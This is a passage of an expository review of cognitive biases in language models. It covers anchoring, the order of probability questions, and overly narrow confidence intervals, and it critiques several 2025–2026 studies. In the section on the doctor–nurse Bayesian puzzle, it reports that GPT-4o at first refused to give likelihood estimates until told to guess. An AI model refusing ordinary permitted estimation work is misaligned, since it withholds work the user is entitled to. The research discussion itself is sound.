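| Probability of 80 before the anchor | 20% | 2.5% |
| Probability of 80 after the anchor | 42.9% | 7.1% |
| Average answer before | 70.0 | 65.6 |
| Average answer after | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| Share of probability moved | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The same push moves almost five times as much probability in the flat distribution. If p is the starting probability of the anchor's value and the anchor multiplies its odds by c, the share moved is

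(c − 1) × p × (1 − p) / (1 + (c − 1) × p)

This formula doesn't include the true answer. If the truth is 75, the second model is badly wrong, but the anchor moves it as far as it would if the truth were 65. Some of the link between certainty and small shifts may therefore come from arithmetic rather than a special defence against anchors. In a real model, the size of the push could also vary with certainty, and Owusu and Feldman's measure doesn't separate that effect from the arithmetic one.

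High anchors had a stronger effect than low ones in nearly all the models, most of all at medium certainty. The analysis controlled for certainty, accuracy and the type of model, but not for how far each anchor was from the model's own estimate. That distance matters in the Gandhi question, where the low anchor (64) is 14 years below the true age of 78 and the high anchor (79) is only one year above it.

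The low-anchor results are also weaker evidence of anchoring. In the two instruction-tuned models, low anchors lowered the average answer on only 50% and 64% of questions, while high anchors raised it on 86% and 78%. The 50% rate, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is what chance would give, so low anchors changed that model's answers, but not in a consistent direction.

Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a large body of text, strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. When they pooled the models, the link was close to zero for the two base models, which have had no post-training, and clearly stronger for the instruction-tuned models and the distilled models, which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

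The results are less consistent for individual models. The link was almost identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama (−0.055 and −0.053), but differed between those of Qwen (−0.023 and −0.084). Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models express certainty on different scales, which would hide the link when their answers are combined. A cut-off such as "distrust any estimate with a top probability under 60%" would therefore need to be checked on each model.

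### From words in the prompt to connections in the network

These experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Valencia-Clavijo tried to measure how much the anchor contributes compared with the rest of the prompt. Each prompt had four fields: a scene ("The spinner stopped at"), a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. Four fields can be included or left out in only 16 combinations, so Valencia-Clavijo could run them all.

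For a candidate answer y, the anchor's contribution is its Banzhaf value, a measure first devised for voting power:

contribution = average over S of [log P(y | S and the anchor) − log P(y | S)]

S stands for each of the eight combinations of the other three fields. Valencia-Clavijo calculated this for every answer from 0% to 100%, averaged the results, and compared the averages for a high and a low anchor.

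The six models were small and old, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the median model's estimate by 7.17 percentage points, an anchoring index of about 0.13. The contribution measure often did not match these shifts. In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors usually raised the estimates but lowered the anchor's measured contribution.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A high anchor could make every percentage a less likely continuation of the prompt, but reduce the probability of low percentages most. The average contribution would then fall while the estimate rose, because the estimate depends only on the percentages' relative probabilities. The averaging also includes some broken prompts, such as one that leaves out the number where the spinner stopped. The method shows that the anchor field changed the probabilities, but it shows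 little about the pull towards the anchor and, as Valencia-Clavijo notes, nothing about the network's internal workings.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked inside the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice items with nine options, including the correct value and both anchors, and shuffled the options to cancel any preference for a letter. The control prompt kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length, so any difference in the models' answers between the prompts must come from the number rather than the mention of a slot machine.

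The number still had an effect in all four models. The options span the distance between the low and high anchors, so adding the average shifts in the two directions approximates an anchoring index. The sum is about 0.34 for instruction-tuned Qwen, 0.25 for base Qwen, and 0.08 to 0.09 for the two Llama models.

To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues needed one number that captures the competition between the truth and the anchor. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token before converting the scores into probabilities. They used the difference between two of these scores:

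m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option

A drop in m means that the anchor's option has become more likely relative to the correct one. For instruction-tuned Qwen, high anchors lowered m by 7.1 on average, which cuts the odds of the correct option against the anchor's option by a factor of about 1,200. For base Llama, low anchors lowered m by only 0.12, which cuts the odds by a factor of 1.13. The change in m usually tracked the shift in the average answer, but the correlation was only 0.18 for instruction-tuned Llama with high anchors.

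The network can be drawn as a graph. Its nodes are mainly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. Its edges carry one node's output to another. Owusu and colleagues scored every node and edge by multiplying how much its signal differed between the control and anchored prompts by how sensitive m was to that signal.

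A high score is only an estimate of importance, so they then tested the top-ranked pieces. They ran the control prompt, kept the signals in those pieces, and replaced all the others with signals from the anchored prompt. If m is 4 in the control prompt, 1 in the anchored prompt, and 3.4 after the replacement, the kept pieces have preserved (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 80%, of the difference.

They repeated this while keeping anything from a tiny fraction of the network to all of it, and combined the results into a score that approaches 1 when a small fraction is enough. With the better of their two ranking methods, edges scored 0.92 to 0.97 and nodes 0.60 to 0.71. Randomly chosen edges scored about 0.25 to 0.33. The anchor's influence therefore runs through a limited set of connections rather than a few "biased" components. However, edges should have some advantage anyway, because they divide the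 network into much finer pieces.

Low and high anchors act through much the same edges in the network. In each model, about two thirds of the top 5% of edges for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors. Edges selected with one kind of anchor worked almost as well on the other, with scores of 0.93 to 0.98. The important edges started mostly in the earlier layers in Llama, which fits the activation-patching results of Huang and colleagues, but mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen.

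Transfer between a base model and its instruction-tuned version was less dependable. With the top 5% of edges, base Qwen's own selection preserved 92% of the difference for low anchors, while the selection from tuned Qwen preserved 29%. In tuned Llama, the same switch from its own selection to its counterpart's lowered the figure from 41% to 17%. Transfer was much better for high anchors. Some of the small selections overshot the full difference, so the individual percentages are unstable, but they are still a good reason to recheck any repair to these edges after further training.

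Such a repair might reduce anchoring but also make a model worse at reading. The connections it cuts may also carry numbers that the model should use, such as last year's sales in a question about this year's. The experiments didn't test this, because they used only irrelevant numbers.

### The claim that anchoring is unavoidable

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue that training cannot remove anchoring from a model that reads and writes in sequence. Their anchoring theorem assumes that attention weights, which set how much each position draws on the others, are never negative, and that at least one position gives positive weight to an earlier one. Causal masking prevents any position from drawing on a later one.

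From these, Wu and colleagues derive that the estimate always contains some information about the anchor:

I(estimate; anchor | question) ≥ I_min > 0

The left side is mutual information, which measures how much an observer could learn about the anchor from the estimate. According to the proof, attention adds part of the anchor's representation to the model's internal state at the question, so the answer can't depend on the question alone.

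The conclusion doesn't follow. A model that attends to every earlier word but always answers 26 satisfies both assumptions, yet its answers don't depend on the anchor. The first assumption guarantees attention between some pair of positions, but not necessarily from the question to the anchor. Standard attention gives every earlier word some weight, so the question does attend to the anchor, but later layers can still cancel that information or leave it unused.

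Even a correct proof would not establish anchoring, which Wu and colleagues define as an estimate that rises when the anchor rises. An estimate can carry information about the anchor without rising with it. For example, GPT-3's estimates of string lengths carried information about the anchor but fell slightly when the anchor was larger.

The theorem's numerical lower bound is impossible in an ordinary experiment. Wu and colleagues make a rough estimate by multiplying 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and by 2 nats of information, which gives at least 3.2 nats. If the anchor is one of two equally likely numbers, the maximum information about it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and even a rough lower bound can't exceed that. The calculation counts the same information again in every layer.

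Their experiment tested how the effect changes with the anchor's position in an eight-sentence context. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, 200 trials each. An exponential curve fit the results better than the alternatives they tried (R² = 0.89). This is evidence about the shape of the effect in models from 2024 or earlier. It can't show that a better-trained model must have the effect, and gpt-oss-120b's median of 0.000 on familiar facts shows that the effect can be too small to matter.

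Wu and colleagues also used the fitted curve to predict that an anchor influences people more when it comes before the background information than when it comes after. They predicted a difference of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and reported 0.52 among 289 participants. But the curve supplies only a factor of about 0.05, which they multiplied by a scaling constant of roughly 7 to 11, set from earlier research on people. The reported result also doesn't match their group means of 0.51 and 0.68 and standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, which imply a difference of about 0.79 standard deviations, well outside the predicted range.

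*Bias by Necessity* makes a similar claim about order, which can be checked against a separate experiment on web search. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), "anchoring" means sensitivity to whichever document comes first. When ten models received all the documents in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine. When the models had to search and open pages themselves, the order of the first results shifted the answers of nine models by 8 to 66 percentage points. Order may have had an undetected effect in the first task, but causal masking was the same in both tasks, so it can't by itself explain such a large difference.

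### Theories of anchoring in people

The oldest explanation is Tversky and Kahneman's insufficient adjustment, in which people move away from the anchor but stop too soon. If so, more effort should reduce the bias, but more thinking did not reliably do so in the reasoning models Kraishan tested. The anchor also affected the models in the multiple-choice experiment, which wrote only a single letter and so could not adjust step by step in writing. No experiment has shown or ruled out gradual adjustment from layer to layer.

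Selective accessibility, an account developed by the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, attributes anchoring to the comparison with the anchor. Someone who considers whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles thinks of reasons why it might be, and still has those reasons in mind when estimating its length. This can't explain all anchoring in language models, because a number from a slot machine shifts small models' answers without any comparison. The account may fit larger models better, since they mostly ignore unrelated numbers but still shift their answers after a comparison. A direct test would be whether a model's written reasoning contains more facts that favour a large value after a high anchor than after a low one.

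People, like the models that Owusu and Feldman tested, anchor more when they are less confident. Owusu and Feldman suggest that both might be giving up some accuracy to save computation. The similarity is weak evidence for a shared cause, because a rational reader who treats the anchor as evidence would also rely on it more when less confident, and because the same push shifts a flat probability distribution more than a peaked one.

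A third theory of human anchoring holds that the anchor distorts the scale on which people judge, so that 500 miles feels shorter after they have thought about 2,000. This distortion should disappear once they consider another number on the same scale. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on one scale before estimating them. Each estimate still leaned towards its own anchor, despite the other comparisons in between, which counts against the theory. The same experiment would be much weaker evidence about a language model, because all thirteen anchors would still be in its prompt when it wrote each estimate, whereas a person has to remember them.

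## The order in which probability questions are asked

A judge with coherent probabilities gives the same forecast of a recession whether that question comes first or follows one about interest rates, provided the earlier question contains no news. Let K be everything the judge knows, Q the earlier question and a the judge's answer to it. Then

P(recession | K, Q, a) = P(recession | K)

Q adds no information by assumption, and a adds none because the judge worked it out from K. This holds even for a model that draws its answers at random, since the randomness has no bearing on the economy. The assumption about Q matters because the judge can learn of an emergency meeting of the central bank from a question that mentions it, and the recession forecast may then reasonably change.

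An earlier answer left in a language model's prompt can act as a self-generated anchor, and the earlier question can lead the model to consider related facts. The rules of probability can also link the two answers. For example, a model that has just put the chance of a recession at 30% should not put the chance of a recession with rising unemployment at 35%. In this case the first answer helps keep the second consistent with it, so order effects are not always harmful.

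### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a puzzle that needs three kinds of probability. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The prior is the probability that the man is the doctor, before any further information. The models then learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and the posterior is the probability that this person is the doctor. The likelihoods are the percentages of doctors (d) and of nurses (n) of that person's sex who perform surgery. Bayes' rule connects them:

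posterior = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × n)

Here p is the prior probability that the person who performed surgery is the doctor.

Each model had 420 conversations. In half of them the likelihood question came before the other two, and in the rest it came last. The questions were asked one at a time, and the earlier answers stayed in the conversation. A second experiment, with 840 conversations per model, replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, and the surgery with a call to air traffic control. The human figures come from experiments that Cao and colleagues published in 2019. The table gives median estimates in percent for when the likelihoods were asked first, then for when they were asked last.

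| Estimate | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor: prior | 75 / 70 | 70 / 73 | 71 / 50 |
| Doctor: posterior | 84 / 99 | 95 / 99 | 100 / 95 |
| Pilot: prior | 80 / 80 | 95 / 80 | 93 / 95 |
| Pilot: posterior | 90 / 90 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 95 |

Claude's prior for the doctor changed the most, from 50% when that question opened the conversation to 71% when it followed the likelihoods. A simple pull towards the earlier numbers can't explain this, because Claude's median likelihoods were 21% for doctors and 0% for nurses, and the prior moved away from both. The subject of the earlier question is a likelier cause, since asking how many male or female doctors operate may steer the model towards occupational statistics and away from an even split. Anchoring could still explain GPT-4o's prior in the pilot puzzle, because a sensible likelihood for pilots is close to 100%.

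Claude's posteriors were more coherent when the likelihoods came first. In every conversation it put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%, which by Bayes' rule makes the posterior 100% whatever the prior. When the likelihoods came first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100%. When the posterior came first, it typically answered 95% and then contradicted this by writing that no nurses perform surgery. But the 0% may be less sensible than the 95%, so Claude's answers may have become more consistent without becoming more accurate. With a prior of 50% and a likelihood of 21% for doctors, a likelihood of just 1% for nurses gives a posterior of 95%.

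GPT-4o also put nurses at zero in 99.3% of its conversations, but its median posterior after doing so was still 95%. A model may not use a relevant number even when it is already in the conversation.

The direction of these effects depends on the puzzle, so no fixed correction would undo them. Asking for likelihoods first lowered GPT-4o's posteriors for the doctor and raised them for the pilot. It raised Claude's prior by 21 points in one puzzle and lowered it by 2 in the other.

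Vitali and Banaji describe the effect on the doctor posteriors as larger in the models than in people, based on a measure that compares ranks and approaches 1 when nearly every answer in one order exceeds nearly every answer in the other. It was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. In percentage points, the effect was largest in people, whose mean posterior was 10 points lower with the likelihoods first, while each model's mean changed by about 3 points. The models' answers varied so little that a small shift separated the answers in the two orders almost completely. In the pilot puzzle, however, order had a clear effect on both models and no detectable effect on people.

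The order tests were exploratory, and Vitali and Banaji did not correct them for the number of comparisons. When the doctor puzzle began by asking for likelihoods, GPT-4o at first refused to give them, so they added a line telling it to give its best guess. GPT-4o's prompts for the two versions of that puzzle therefore differ in wording as well as order. Claude's prompts did not need this change.

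### A check on o3

Reversing two probability questions made little difference to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, had models judge 121 board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, before any play. One question asked for the chance that the first player would win if the game did not end in a draw (w). The other asked for the chance of a draw (d). The researchers combined the answers into the first player's expected payoff, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1:

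payoff = (1 − d) × (2w − 1)

With the draw question first, o3's average payoffs for the games stayed close to those in the original order.

This check could miss some changes in the underlying probabilities. If o3's answers in one order were 70% for w and 20% for a draw, the payoff would be 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Answers of 66% and 0% in the other order would give the same payoff. If o3's estimate of w is 50%, the payoff is zero for any chance of a draw. Collins and colleagues also caution that other models may be more sensitive to the order.

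The conditions for o3 also favoured stable answers. It saw both questions at once and could reason about the game before answering either, whereas GPT-4o and Claude got their questions one at a time and had to reply in a fixed format. A game's rules also give a model a basis for calculation, while nothing in the hospital puzzle settles which of two strangers is the doctor. The two results are therefore compatible, but the comparison can't show whether o3's answers were more stable because of its reasoning, the layout of the questions or their subject.

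### The QQ equality

Reversing the order of two questions in a human survey can change the answers to each, but the share of people who answer the two differently tends to stay about the same. In a 1997 Gallup poll, half the respondents judged whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then judged Al Gore, and the other half judged Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The share of respondents who gave different answers for the two men was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) uses this poll to introduce the QQ equality, the rule behind this pattern.

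The QQ (quantum question) equality holds when two yes-or-no answers have the same chance of matching in both orders. Here is an invented example for questions A and B:

| | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| No to both | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Different answers | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The answers match with probability 0.70 in both columns, so the equality holds, but there is still an order effect. However the mismatches split between yes-no and no-yes, the two questions' yes rates add up to 1.10 in the first column and 0.80 in the second, so at least one rate must change with the order. If the mismatches split evenly, each question gets 55% yes answers in the first column and 40% in the second.

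Probability theory doesn't require the equality, because a different group of respondents answers the questions in each order. According to Kang, an earlier analysis of 72 datasets, mostly national surveys, found that the equality held closely. A model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement had predicted this. In that model, answering one question changes the respondent's state before the next.

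An ordinary habit of repeating oneself gives the same result. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If the yes rates in first position are a and b, and the fresh answers are independent, then

chance of a match = r + (1 − r) × [a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)]

Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so the equality always holds. With a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the chance of a match is 0.60 in both orders. A's yes rate falls from 70% when it is asked first to 66% when it is asked second, and B's rises from 50% to 54%. If respondents repeated themselves more often when B came first, say with r = 0.4, the chance of a match in that order would rise to 0.70 and the equality would fail.

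Satisfying the equality therefore doesn't show that a model is "quantum", and a model may violate it only because it repeats its first answer more often in one order than in the other. Simple repetition doesn't fully explain order effects in people. It predicts larger shifts when the two questions' yes rates differ more, but human data show almost no such relationship.

### An audit with saturated answers

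Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three were versions of survey questions with the names changed, and five were new. For each pair, Kang read the model's probabilities for the two possible answers to the first question, then wrote each answer into the conversation in turn and read the probabilities for the second question. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on the first question, and 0.9 on the second after a first "yes", the probability of two yeses is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions reversed to compare the two orders.

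Question order had a large effect. In 14 of the 18 pairs, the changes in the two yes rates added up to more than 30 percentage points. The equality held for 5 of the 18 pairs, counting it as held if the chance of a match differed by no more than 0.02.

These verdicts are little evidence of how the model arrives at its answers, because most of the answers had nearly all the probability on one option. Kang called a pair saturated if one option had more than 99% of the probability in over half the measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent in a given year left 7 of 8 pairs saturated.

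When both answers are nearly certain, they match almost always or almost never, so the equality tends either to hold trivially or to fail completely. It held trivially for one historical pair of questions. In one order, the model answered yes to both with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61, while in the other order it answered no to both every time. Each question's yes rate differed by 39 percentage points between the orders, but the equality held exactly because the answers always matched.

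The results also depended on how the answers were labelled. In the 13 pairs with lettered options, Kang ran every question twice, swapping the letters A and B the second time. For one pair, the difference in the chance of a mismatch was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 was far from both. In four pairs, the labelling changed the verdict on the equality.

Kang recommends checking for saturation and swapping the labels before interpreting such results. In spot checks, the model's actual replies agreed with the probabilities, so a simple measurement error is unlikely. The audit covers only one small model, but the warning applies to any study that treats a model's probabilities as the spread of opinion in a population. Human survey percentages reflect disagreement among many people, which sampling one model many times does not recreate.

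### Separate and joint calls

Asking each question in a separate call removes order effects, but it also stops the model from checking one answer against another. Jhang measured the consequences in Experiment D using the conjunction rule. Under this rule, the probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one. The main items were 20 character sketches, one of which described Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees. The model judged how likely it was that he belonged to a birdwatching club (A), that he drove a long-haul truck (B), that both were true, and that at least one was. It gave the four probabilities either in separate calls or all in one call.

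Jhang's measure was the signed excess:

signed excess = P(A and B) − P(B)

A coherent answer makes this zero or negative. Separate calls produced a higher signed excess than joint calls in all four configurations that Jhang tested formally:

| Configuration | Separate minus joint, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 3.37 |
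| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 3.34 |

The direction of the effect was statistically reliable in each case, but every estimate was below 5 points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

The signed excess can be higher without more violations of the rule. For example, a model might give B 10% in both formats, and give the conjunction 9% in a separate call and 6% in a joint one. Both answers obey the rule, but the signed excess is 3 points higher with separate calls. Something like this probably happened to some extent, because the average excess was below zero even with separate calls for Sonnet 5.5 and for Flash at its high setting.

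Random variation between calls can produce violations without changing the average. If a model's answers centre on 6% for B and 5% for the conjunction, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, the conjunction is 1 point lower on average. But the difference between two separate answers has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the conjunction comes out higher about 36% of the time. In a joint call, the 6% is already in the text, so the model can give a lower number for the conjunction. Random variation averages out over many calls, however, so it doesn't explain the shift in the mean that Jhang found. The joint prompt makes the logical relation visible and puts the earlier numbers in the text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

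In a different task, Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found a drawback to asking for several estimates in one query. They gave models two points on an unknown curve, named the family of curves it came from, and asked for its height at other positions. They asked about each position in a separate "pointwise" query or about all of them in one "joint" query. In a joint reply, the model bases later values partly on earlier ones, including any that are too high.

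Over 50 runs per condition, joint replies formed more coherent curves than pointwise answers but followed the two given points less closely. Across six models, joint replies also fitted the stated family of curves less often, which is consistent with early errors spreading through the list. Pointwise answers still formed plausible curves, even though each came from a separate call without access to the others, presumably because the model used the same default shape each time.

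The format also affected how well the answers reflected uncertainty. When Lei and Cooper warned the models that the data did not determine a single curve, pointwise answers spread out, most of all where many curves were possible, while joint answers responded much less. A joint reply could also have high token probabilities and still differ from one run to the next, because the first values largely determine the rest. The probabilities within one joint reply can therefore understate how uncertain the whole list is.

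The order of evidence also matters. Bayes' rule multiplies the contributions of successive observations, so a coherent judge reaches the same conclusion in any order. When Lei and Cooper revealed the points on a curve one after another, the models' confidence first fell and then recovered. It reached its minimum earlier if the most informative points came first. The models could end in different states when the same points were shown in a different order, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, always ended in the same state.

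Joint calls can improve coherence and make errors dependent for the same reason, which is that later answers follow earlier ones. Suppose a model forecasts the chance of recession in four countries, and each answer has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Separate calls might leave these errors independent, while a joint call might give every pair a correlation of 0.6. If σ is the standard deviation of each error and ρ the correlation, then

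variance of the difference between two answers = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

variance of the average of four answers = σ²(1 + 3ρ) / 4

| Standard deviation of the error, in points | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Difference between two answers | 14.1 | 8.9 |
| Average of four answers | 5.0 | 8.4 |

Asking about all four countries in one call is better for judging which country is at greater risk, because a shared error cancels when one answer is subtracted from another. It is worse for estimating the average risk, because a first answer that is too high raises the others, so averaging removes little of the error. Separate calls prevent one answer from influencing the next, but if training has led the model to overestimate the risk of recession everywhere, all four answers will still be too high.

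## How narrow model intervals are, and how they can be widened

Most language models give intervals that are far too narrow, even when each question gets its own call. In a large 2026 test on forecasts, 90% intervals contained the true value 62% to 79% of the time. In another test, on survey statistics, 95% intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. People also give intervals that are too narrow. The most reliable fix is to resize the intervals by an amount learned from questions with known answers, but the resized intervals are no longer guaranteed to contain the true value at the intended rate when the new questions differ from those.

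### Overprecision in people

In the experiments described in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1969), students, most of them at Harvard Business School, gave low and high values for unknown quantities. One group aimed for 98% ranges, with a 1% chance of a miss on each side. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that 46% of the true values fell outside these ranges instead of 2%. Another group gave 99.8% ranges, which allow a tenth as many misses, but 40% of the true values still fell outside.

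After two further groups saw their results and were urged to spread out their extreme values, their misses fell from 39% to 23%. Relevant data did not always help. In a 1973 experiment, every question came with historical figures, yet 42% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges. Some weather forecasters, who learn their results every day, did much better. In two studies, their 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature contained the true value 73% and 79% of the time. According to Moore and Healy, 90% intervals from ordinary participants contain the true value less than 50% of the time.

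### Small models and powers of ten

Epstein and colleagues built the FermiEval benchmark from estimation questions in Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They used 500 questions to fit corrections and another 500 for testing. They prompted the models for two whole numbers, L and U, such that 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ was a confidence interval at a stated level. The main models were small and cheap, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

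On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed the coverage, which stayed between 59% and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. The coarse scale doesn't explain this low coverage, because a well-calibrated model limited to whole powers often has to include slightly more probability than the prompt requested, which should make its coverage a little too high.

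The misses were also large. GPT-4o-mini's average interval score at the 99% level was 237.57. At that level, the score multiplies the distance of each miss by 200, so nearly all of the total comes from misses unless the intervals were enormously wide. On missed questions, the correct answer would then lie outside the interval by more than three powers of ten on average. A few extreme cases may dominate this average, since the benchmark allows answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

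### Larger models on survey statistics and forecasts

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with two non-reasoning models as controls. They wrote 400 questions, 100 each from data on personality, American health, health around the world and the labour market. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. They computed the answers from raw data so a model could not answer by recalling a published figure.

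Coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 9% to 44%. Larger models had higher coverage, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. More reasoning effort widened the intervals relative to the estimates but did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage, much as the benchmark OpenEstimate had found. The effort levels are hard to compare because the models left different questions unanswered at different settings. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its token limit and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions.

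Many intervals were also in the wrong place. On the American health questions, the models' median prediction was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. This is better described as a tendency to guess low than as "anchoring towards low values", as Hobor and colleagues call it, because the prompt contained no outside number.

Coverage was higher on forecasts. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave eleven models 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in the silver supply. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from before that period. No model's 90% intervals reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than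 older ones from the same company, so models released since may do somewhat better still.

Most models' intervals contained the true value over 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Still, the intervals tended to be wider where the estimates were further off, so their widths give some indication of how hard a question was.

Unlike the small models in FermiEval, these models responded to the requested confidence level. Three of them gave wider intervals when the level rose from 80% to 90% and 95%, but not wide enough, and their coverage fell further below the requested level as it rose. When the prompt named no level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

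More reasoning helped some models too. Coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort for Claude Opus 4.5, and by about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 had 77.1% at low effort and 76.0% at high effort, a difference that could easily be chance. A forecast with background information may give a model more to reason about than a question about German personality scores.

Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5, whose intervals had 43% coverage on survey statistics and 65% to 73% on forecasts. The choice of model therefore can't explain the gap. Neither can the requested confidence level, which was higher for the survey questions. The remaining possible explanations are the subject matter, the background information and the wording of the request.

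### What a "95% confidence interval" asks for

Hobor and colleagues wanted a credible interval, which expresses how unsure the model is about the answer, but their sample prompt asked for "a 95% confidence interval". In survey research, this phrase usually refers to sampling error, the uncertainty from surveying only part of a population. A model could therefore have given a good interval for sampling error instead of one for its own uncertainty.

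Suppose the true figure is 20% in a sample of 500 people. The sampling error is then

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points either way. The median error of Claude Opus 4.5 was about 23% of the true value, which would be 4.6 points here. An interval of plus or minus 3.5 points would miss more than half the time, even if the model had calculated the sampling error perfectly.

Changing the wording would test this. The prompt could ask for "a range that you think has a 95% chance of containing the figure computed from this survey", and add that the range should allow for misremembering or guessing wrongly. If coverage rose sharply on the same questions, the original phrase was part of the problem. The prompt could also give a sample size of 500 people in one version and 50,000 in another. Sampling error would be ten times smaller in the second version, but a model's ignorance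 of the figure should hardly change.

This misreading can't explain the whole shortfall. FermiEval's prompt also uses the term "confidence interval", but its questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, aren't answered by sampling. Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a "prediction interval" for a future value, and coverage was still 11 to 28 points too low.

People make a comparable mistake even without confusion about terms. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked people to judge how widely the values in a population were spread. The participants gave roughly the real spread, without widening it to allow for their own ignorance of the population. Someone might correctly allow for how much a distant city's temperature varies from day to day in May, but not for being unsure of the average. The bias can reverse when that kind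 of ignorance is absent. Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, found that people's distributions were too wide for chance events with known probabilities.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage in FermiEval with a theory they call the perception tunnel. It supposes that a model has a full probability distribution over possible answers, but on each query uses only a slice of it and treats that slice as the whole distribution. The slice contains a share b of the total probability, and its position varies randomly between queries.

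The effect on coverage follows if every value is replaced by its percentile in the full distribution. Let the slice start at position I and end at I + b, and let the requested level be 1 − α. The model cuts a fraction α/2 off each end of the slice:

lower bound = I + b × α/2

upper bound = I + b × (1 − α/2)

coverage = upper bound − lower bound = b × (1 − α)

The last line assumes that the full distribution is well calibrated, so that the truth is equally likely to fall at any percentile. With b = 0.65 and a slice from the 20th to the 85th percentile, a 90% interval leaves out 3.25 percentile points at each end of the slice. It runs from the 23.25th to the 81.75th percentile and contains the truth 58.5% of the time.

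| Requested level | Predicted coverage, b = 0.65 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The theory correctly predicts that coverage levels off far below 99%, but the fit is loose. Observed coverage at the 90% level is 4.5 points above the prediction, and each observed figure has a standard error of about 2 points. A simpler explanation fits at least as well. GPT-4o-mini may give much the same range whatever confidence level it is asked for, in which case its coverage would be about 62% at every level.

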